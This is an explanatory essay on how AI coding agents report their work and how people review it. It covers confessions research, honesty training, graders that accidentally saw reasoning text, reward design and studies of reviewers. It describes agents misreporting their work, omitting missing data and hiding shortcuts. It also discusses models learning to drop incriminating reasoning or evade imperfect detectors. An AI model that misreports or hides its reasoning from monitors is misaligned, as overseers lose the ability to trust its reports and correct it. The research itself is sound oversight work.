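Models were more likely to leave a failure out of their confession when they were confused than when they had broken a rule on purpose. Some false claims in work reports also look like honest mistakes. For example, the agent that reported "All clean" after reading "Checked 236 files" may have misunderstood the tool, in which case it would probably have repeated the mistake in a confession.

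Models can also admit to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. It claimed to have them in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. Reviewers should therefore check admissions against the diff and the log, as they would any other claim.

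### Asking for a similar report without training

Most teams can't retrain a commercial model, but they can prompt it to list its shortcomings. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested whether this works, using 100 artificial logs in which an agent ran one query, then sent a broader one that never returned data. Each log ended with a question that only the broader query could answer, so an accurate report would have told the user that the answer wasn't available yet.

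Rocchia gave the logs to GPT-5.6 Sol under four conditions. In two of them, the model had to add a structured record to its answer. The short record listed only findings, while the full one also had a section for unresolved items, which the model could fill in or declare empty. Another model then classified the written answers:

| Added to the prompt | Omits the missing data | Mentions it but answers anyway | Reports that it can't answer yet |
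|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Short record | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| Full record | 70 | 26 | 4 |

The last column is unreliable, because Rocchia agreed with only 11 of the 15 classifications he checked there. The much larger shift from the first column to the second is more reliable. One sentence about honesty improved the answers far more than a detailed form did, though most of the "honest" answers still relied on old data.

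In two runs, 70 and 71 of the 100 full records listed nothing as unresolved, despite the missing data. In the run that produced the table, the other 30 records reported it, but the answers they accompanied did too, so no record revealed a gap that its answer had left out. Yet when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs he tried.

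This is a warning about the export template, which makes the agent write "none" instead of leaving a field empty. An agent may well write "none" when it isn't true, but a program can catch some of these false entries. For example, it can search the log for tool calls that never returned a result and reject a "none" under "Not-tested" if one of them matters.

Rocchia tested one model in one artificial situation, using the record format of a tool he had written. Unlike with confessions, the model wrote its records together with the answer instead of afterwards, and it had no training or separate reward for honesty. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

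### Whether honesty carries over to new settings

A developer can't train a model on every kind of fault, so the training is only useful if honesty carries over to faults it didn't cover. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives some reason to think it can. Models trained to admit factual errors on simple questions also became more willing to admit hidden objectives.

However, those objectives came from the prompt, which also told the models to keep them secret. The researchers caution that the result may not hold for objectives a model learns in training, because it might pursue them without being able to describe them. A coding agent's preference for quick fixes would be one of these learned objectives.

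It's also hard to tell what honesty training teaches. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trained Qwen models on several datasets meant to make them more honest. For comparison, it also trained them on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset not designed for honesty, which also produced high honesty scores. After DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the Alpaca answers, training on them left the scores near the starting level. Some of the apparent gain in honesty may therefore have come from the values in the original answers. A developer who trains an agent to write honest records should compare it with one trained on ordinary records of the same kind.

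Independent replication has barely begun. Abhishu describes a small reproduction of the confessions work with models of around 8 billion parameters, but the forum LessWrong rejected the write-up for insufficient quality, so it adds little evidence.

### When graders can read the reasoning text

If a grader deducts points because the agent's reasoning includes "Dropping inactive accounts is the quickest way to get under an hour", the model can avoid the penalty by finding a better method or by leaving out that sentence. Leaving it out is usually easier, but then the filter that drops those accounts remains and the reviewer loses the best clue to it.

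AI companies therefore try to keep reasoning text away from graders, but they have made mistakes. OpenAI discovered that graders had received the reasoning text during part of several models' training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at training tasks. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic. The most recent one exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts for Claude Mythos.

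OpenAI concluded that its error had probably done little harm. It found that access to the reasoning text had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how much the reasoning text revealed had stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but points out that this evidence could miss a narrow effect. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those attempts. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning text stayed as informative as before, so a general measure wouldn't detect the loss.

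Admissions that a shortcut was the real reason for an edit might be similarly rare, so a developer who wants to know whether they are disappearing has to look for them specifically.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning and that developers store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company evaluates how well monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

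Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not prevent training from affecting it. Redwood Research notes that rewards for a model's outputs can also change its reasoning text, an effect known as spillover. A model that learns to write reassuring records might start to reason in the same reassuring tone.

### Rewarding only the claims a checker can settle

A rationale record is useful to a reviewer partly because the model gets little reward for making it look good. If developers reward records that persuade a grader, the model will learn to write persuasive reasons, and its records will be less informative. Yang and colleagues propose rewarding accuracy instead. They would score the report separately from the work and check each claim against the log, perhaps with a detector like theirs.

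The details of the reward matter. Suppose a supported claim earns 1 point, an unsupported one costs *k* points, and the model thinks a claim has probability *p* of being supported. Including the claim pays on average if

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 4, the model should make only claims that it is more than 80% sure of. But if supported claims earn nothing, the model does better to leave out any claim it doubts even slightly, and an empty report gets the best possible score. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing any scoring method on an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same work. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one of them, a button. An accurate report would still claim the other six and say that the button was missed, while an overcautious one would withdraw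 the whole claim.

They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Training would favour whatever wording got through.

Evidence is harder to fake when it can be checked by running it. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes training a model to judge whether code was correct. At first, the researchers rewarded only the right verdict. Since 85% of the training examples were faulty, the model could do well by mostly answering "faulty". Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on other examples stayed between 56% and 58%. The researchers then withheld most of the reward for a correct "faulty" verdict unless the model also supplied a counterexample that held up when run. They gave no reward for the correctness of the model's written diagnosis.

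A similar division could reconcile training on checked reports with leaving reasoning text alone:

- **The work:** graders see the diff, the test results and the agent's actions, but not the record or the reasoning text. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind, which looks for cheating in an agent's commands, network use, edits and final patch.
- **Factual claims in the record:** a checker compares them with the request, the diff and the log. It rewards supported claims and penalises unsupported ones, as well as significant changes that the record omits. This score doesn't affect the reward for the work.
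- **Stated reasons:** these earn nothing unless an experiment, such as a removal test, has confirmed them.
- **Reasoning text:** people and monitors may read it to find problems, but it never affects a reward.

A program has to remove the reasoning text from the log before the checker sees it. Otherwise, an agent that gives the retention notes as its reason in the record but mentions the deadline in its reasoning would lose points for the contradiction. It could avoid the penalty by correcting the record, or by leaving the deadline out of its reasoning.

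Spillover would still be possible, because the same network writes the reasoning text and the record. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporter as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the main model works. Training the adapter can't change how the main model works or reasons, whereas confession training changes the main model's own weights.

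Neither Yang and colleagues' proposal nor this combination has been tested as a training method. Even if the combination worked, it would do little for variant three, where every claim the checker can settle is true. The model would get no reward for claiming that the notes were the reason for the filter, whether or not it was true, and a reviewer would have no more grounds to believe the claim than before.

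## What human reviewers do with recorded rationales

An accurate record is useful only if reviewers read it and it helps them judge the change. Developers often skip agents' explanations, and the few experiments on how explanations affect reviewers suggest that explanations raise trust or confidence more readily than accuracy.

### Who reads the explanations

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open bug reports, feature requests and similar tasks in projects they had already contributed to. After editing the code, the agent usually gave a short explanation of its changes.

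The developers checked the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code, but read the explanation after only 31%. They read both after 23%, and the explanation alone after about 8%. The three developers who had used Cursor before read explanations after 18% of these responses, and the other 16 did so after 35%. In a questionnaire, the developers ranked detailed explanations of code changes as the agent's least important feature. Only 16% of their follow-up prompts asked the agent to explain a change.

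These developers needed explanations less than most reviewers do. They had written the prompts themselves and watched the agent work during 95% of the responses that changed code, while a colleague who opens the pull request the next day has done neither. The explanations also weren't very good. Five developers complained about their length, and one searched the web for a link that was already in the agent's long answer. Others lost confidence when the agent insisted that a wrong fix was right, or dropped its explanation as soon as they objected. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model by now, and most of the developers were new to Cursor.

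Reviewers of larger changes want more explanation. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 17 practitioners on reviewing agents' changes to several files at once. The participants complained that the agents' output didn't include the reasons for choosing a solution, the assumptions behind it or the alternatives. When they voted on which groups of problems were dangerous, 12 of the 17 votes went to trust problems.

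Seven of them returned to design a better tool, in which the reviewer starts with an overview, then looks at single files, and then at *chunks*. A chunk is the smallest set of edits that a team can apply together without breaking the program or its tests. Each chunk links to the part of the prompt that led to it and to the matching reasoning text. In a follow-up survey, 43 practitioners rated the chunk view 3.91 out of 5 and the overview 3.50, but they had only seen an animated demonstration.

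The two studies are consistent if developers skip explanations that repeat the diff but want ones that add to it. Other complaints support this reading. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes the engineer Kenton Varda, who had banned his team from using AI-written change descriptions. Varda found that they listed details he could see in the code and left out the broader framing he needed. In *Please keep code descriptions simple*, Lahtinen (2026) asks contributors to explain why they changed something, not what they changed. Commenters in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describe having to reconstruct the intent behind AI-generated code because nobody had recorded it.

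However, people may ask for reasons and then not read them. The workshop collected wishes, whereas Kumar and colleagues observed behaviour. Reviewers' decisions also suggest that reasons may go unread, even within one agent's work. In the data from Rabbi and colleagues, 59.6% of Claude Code's messages that explained both what changed and why belonged to accepted pull requests, compared with 60.2% of its other messages. Copilot's figures were 45.6% and 48.1%.

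Most people who read a recorded rationale may do so after the review. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) report that developers value explanations of purpose and code for preserving a project's history. Even if a reviewer skips the rationale for adding a filter, it can still help someone who wants to remove that filter three years later.

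### More trust, but not clearly better judgement

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from an AI reviewer. They asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine small pull requests from a public Python project. GPT-4o had already recommended a decision on each. Every participant saw three pull requests with only the recommendation, three that also had review comments, and three that had review comments and detailed explanations attached to particular lines.

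| What participants saw | Trust, out of 5 | Agreed with the AI | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 seconds |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants trusted the AI more with full explanations than with none, and they agreed with it more often when they saw comments than when they saw only the recommendation.

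Gao and colleagues measured trust, agreement, time and the reasons that participants gave for their decisions. They couldn't measure whether explanations help people catch errors, because the AI's recommendation always matched what the project had done. Someone who agreed every time without reading the code would have got a perfect score. The 89.2% score could therefore reflect good judgement, blind trust or some of each.

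The comments averaged 320 words, which take about 80 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Participants who saw comments took no longer than those who saw only a recommendation, so they must have skipped much of the text or spent less time on the code.

One advantage of detailed explanations may be that they give readers more to disagree with. All the answers that questioned the AI's reasoning came from participants who saw the full explanations. One participant noticed that the AI's argument didn't fit its verdict, and accepted a change the AI had recommended rejecting. This is only tentative evidence, because there were few such answers and a programming error had paired some pull requests with some conditions more often than others.

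An experiment with real errors gives more reason for concern. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether LLM-written *postconditions*, short checks of what must be true of a function's result, were correct. Each programmer saw ten functions with one postcondition each. Some saw no comment on the postcondition, while others saw a comment that matched it exactly, added a condition, left one out, or did both.

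The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. One function returned the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. Its faulty postcondition failed on some valid results when an input list contained duplicates. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that postcondition noticed the fault, although 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

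Comments didn't significantly improve programmers' accuracy, even when they matched the postcondition exactly. Comments that left out a condition seemed to lower accuracy, from 62.7% with no comment to 54.3%. Kaufman and colleagues treat that gap as anecdotal, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Confidence rose from 3.99 out of 5 without a comment to 4.25 with an incomplete one.

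An incomplete comment resembles the record in variant two of the export example, which is true but omits the filter. If the result applies here, that record could leave a reviewer more confident but no better at spotting the missing accounts. It may not apply, because the programmers judged checks on short functions rather than changes to a project, and the comments described what the checks did, not why anyone had written them.

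A follow-up with ten other programmers, who talked through their thinking, suggests how this happens. In 31 of 50 cases, they read the English text first and then looked at the code to confirm it. They often tried to think of an input that would break the postcondition, but mostly when they already suspected a fault. A reassuring comment could keep them from suspecting one.

Reviewers can also approve an agent's work without understanding it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small browser game. Half used an agent that edited their files, showed them the diffs and summarised its work. The rest used a chatbot that gave only general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. The diffs and summaries evidently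 didn't help them understand the code as well as writing it would have.

The students who accepted edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, while those who let edits through by sending the next prompt answered 62% correctly. How they reviewed the edits may have mattered, but the groups had only seven and six students, and the first group had also done better on a quiz beforehand.

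Developers are aware of the danger but don't seem to know what to do about it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the surveyed developers worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. They suggested useful strategies for the other severe problems they reported with AI-assisted review, but not for this one.

### The trial that would settle it

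No published trial appears to have compared how often reviewers with and without a recorded rationale catch changes that conflict with the request. Reviewers have plenty of room to improve. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of code reviews missed bugs in approved commits.

Gao and colleagues suggest an experiment that combines three levels of explanation with correct and flawed AI recommendations. A trial of rationale records could adapt that design:

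1. Prepare two versions of each change, one that meets the request and one with a planted mismatch, such as the filter.
2. Give every reviewer the request and the diff. For the flawed changes, give a third of the reviewers no record, a third a candid record like the one in variant one, and a third a record that omits the problem, as in variant two. For the sound changes, give either no record or an accurate one.
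3. Ask reviewers to accept or reject each change and name any problem. Count a flawed change as caught only if the reviewer names the planted mismatch.
4. Compare how many flawed changes each group catches, how many sound changes it rejects, how long it takes and how confident it is.
5. Have half of the reviewers who get a record read it before the diff, and the other half after.

The misleading records are essential, because a trial with only candid ones would make rationales look too good. Suppose a candid record raises the share of flawed changes that reviewers catch by *g* percentage points, and a misleading one lowers it by *l* points. If a share *q* of flawed changes come with misleading records, recording rationales helps overall when

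(1 − *q*)*g* > *ql*, which means *q* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

For example, if the gain (*g*) were 20 points and the loss (*l*) were 10, records would help unless more than two thirds of the flawed changes had misleading records. Nobody has measured *g* or *l* for reviews of agents' changes.

The trial would be feasible. Suppose reviewers catch half of the flawed changes without a record, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 65%. They would need about 170 reviews of flawed changes in each of the three groups, or 510 in total. If each person reviews ten changes, five of them flawed, that takes about 100 reviewers. The trial would need somewhat more than that, because reviews by the same person aren't independent and comparing reading orders takes more data. Ten changes is probably the limit per person, since participants in a pilot by Kaufman and colleagues began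 to lose attention after ten much smaller tasks.

### Working rules until then

Without such a trial, the evidence for any review routine is indirect. It does favour a few habits.

Reviewers should read the request first, then the diff, and only then the rationale. A reviewer who has just read "The data must stay unchanged" will probably question `WHERE status = 'active'`, while one who has first read "Rewrote the account query. Run time falls from 94 to 31 minutes" may look at the same line to confirm that the query is faster. Programmers in the think-aloud sessions read code this way, looking for confirmation. Information from outside the code can also affect a decision. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to reject the same pull request if they believed that a woman or an automated program, rather than a man, had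 written it. None of these studies compared reading orders, so the recommended order is a reasonable guess.

When a change spans forty files, few people can start with the raw diff, and the workshop participants wanted an overview first. Grouping the files by requirement gives reviewers an overview that doesn't include a justification for the change. They can then take the groups one at a time and write a sentence on what each does before opening the recorded rationale. Looking for an input that would break the change also helps, even when nothing seems wrong.

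The record itself should start with its assumptions and untested parts. Many reviewers won't read to the end, and these are the items they can't get from the diff. If the agent needs a decision, it should ask for it at the top. Pirouzkhah and colleagues analysed 80,000 pull requests and found that stating what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor, among the elements of a description, of acceptance and of reviewers' engagement. That is a correlation, and authors who ask clear questions may also write better code, but the habit costs one line. After the subject line, the record for the export could begin:

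```
Please decide: May the export leave out inactive accounts?
Assumption: The recipients do not need them | not checked
Not-tested: Whether the old and new exports hold the same accounts
```

Records should also be short, given the complaints about long ones. The agent can leave out its description of the code, because the reviewer has the diff. It should never leave out an effect such as the missing accounts, since incomplete comments did worst in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. Longer explanations can go in a section that stays folded until the reader clicks on it, as Willison (2026) recommends for agent-written text in *Hide your slop PR descriptions*. That would also make it easier to read the diff first.

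It helps to separate what the agent observed from what it concluded. Willison quotes another programmer, Armin Ronacher, who wants bug reports limited to the command someone ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error. Ronacher has seen too many AI-written reports full of confident guesses about causes. The tested items in a rationale record would benefit from the same limits. For example, the agent would write "One timed run took 31 minutes", which a reviewer can find in the log, rather than "The export is now reliably fast", which is a conclusion.

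Finally, a team should choose some changes at random and check every claim in their records against the log. Reviewers can't rely on their own doubts to choose records, because the programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues tested were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A small sample is enough to reveal a common problem. If 37% of a team's reports contained an unsupported claim, as in the sample that Yang and colleagues checked, five random checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one such report. If the share were 5%, the team would need 45 checks for the same chance. Risky changes, such as those that delete data or affect payments, still need a full check.

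### What the Rust compiler project asks of submitters

Open-source projects often receive changes from strangers, and reviewers can't tell how well a stranger understands code that a model wrote. The maintainers of the compiler for the Rust programming language have responded with detailed rules. According to the rustc-dev-guide's *Writing LLM-created code*, contributors must find a reviewer who volunteers for the work before they write any code with an LLM. They must write the pull-request description, commit messages and all GitHub comments themselves, and the project won't merge LLM-written code without automated tests.

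Contributors must also disclose how they used an LLM. They can have a model check the disclosure privately, but not draft or rewrite it. The disclosure is meant to show whether the model came up with the idea or only implemented it, not which model they used, so the project rejects a bare "Generated with Claude Code".

Before submitting, contributors should reread the whole diff, not just their conversation with the agent. The guide suggests questions they should be able to answer, including why this is the right fix, what other fixes were possible, which behaviour stays the same, which test establishes that, and finally, what they are still unsure about. A rationale record covers much the same points, but here a person has to answer the questions.

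This rule makes sense given the students who couldn't answer questions about their own code. Contributors who have to write the description may discover that they don't understand their code, which a fluent description by the agent would hide from a reviewer. But people often leave out their reasons, and a contributor can still paraphrase the agent's reasons without checking them.

A commit message written by an agent, like the template for the export, would break these rules. A contributor can still have the agent keep a record, store it privately with the log, and use it to prepare a description. After checking with the recipients of the export, the contributor might write a disclosure in their own words: "I asked for a faster export. The LLM came up with the filter and wrote it. I checked with the recipients, who don't need inactive accounts."
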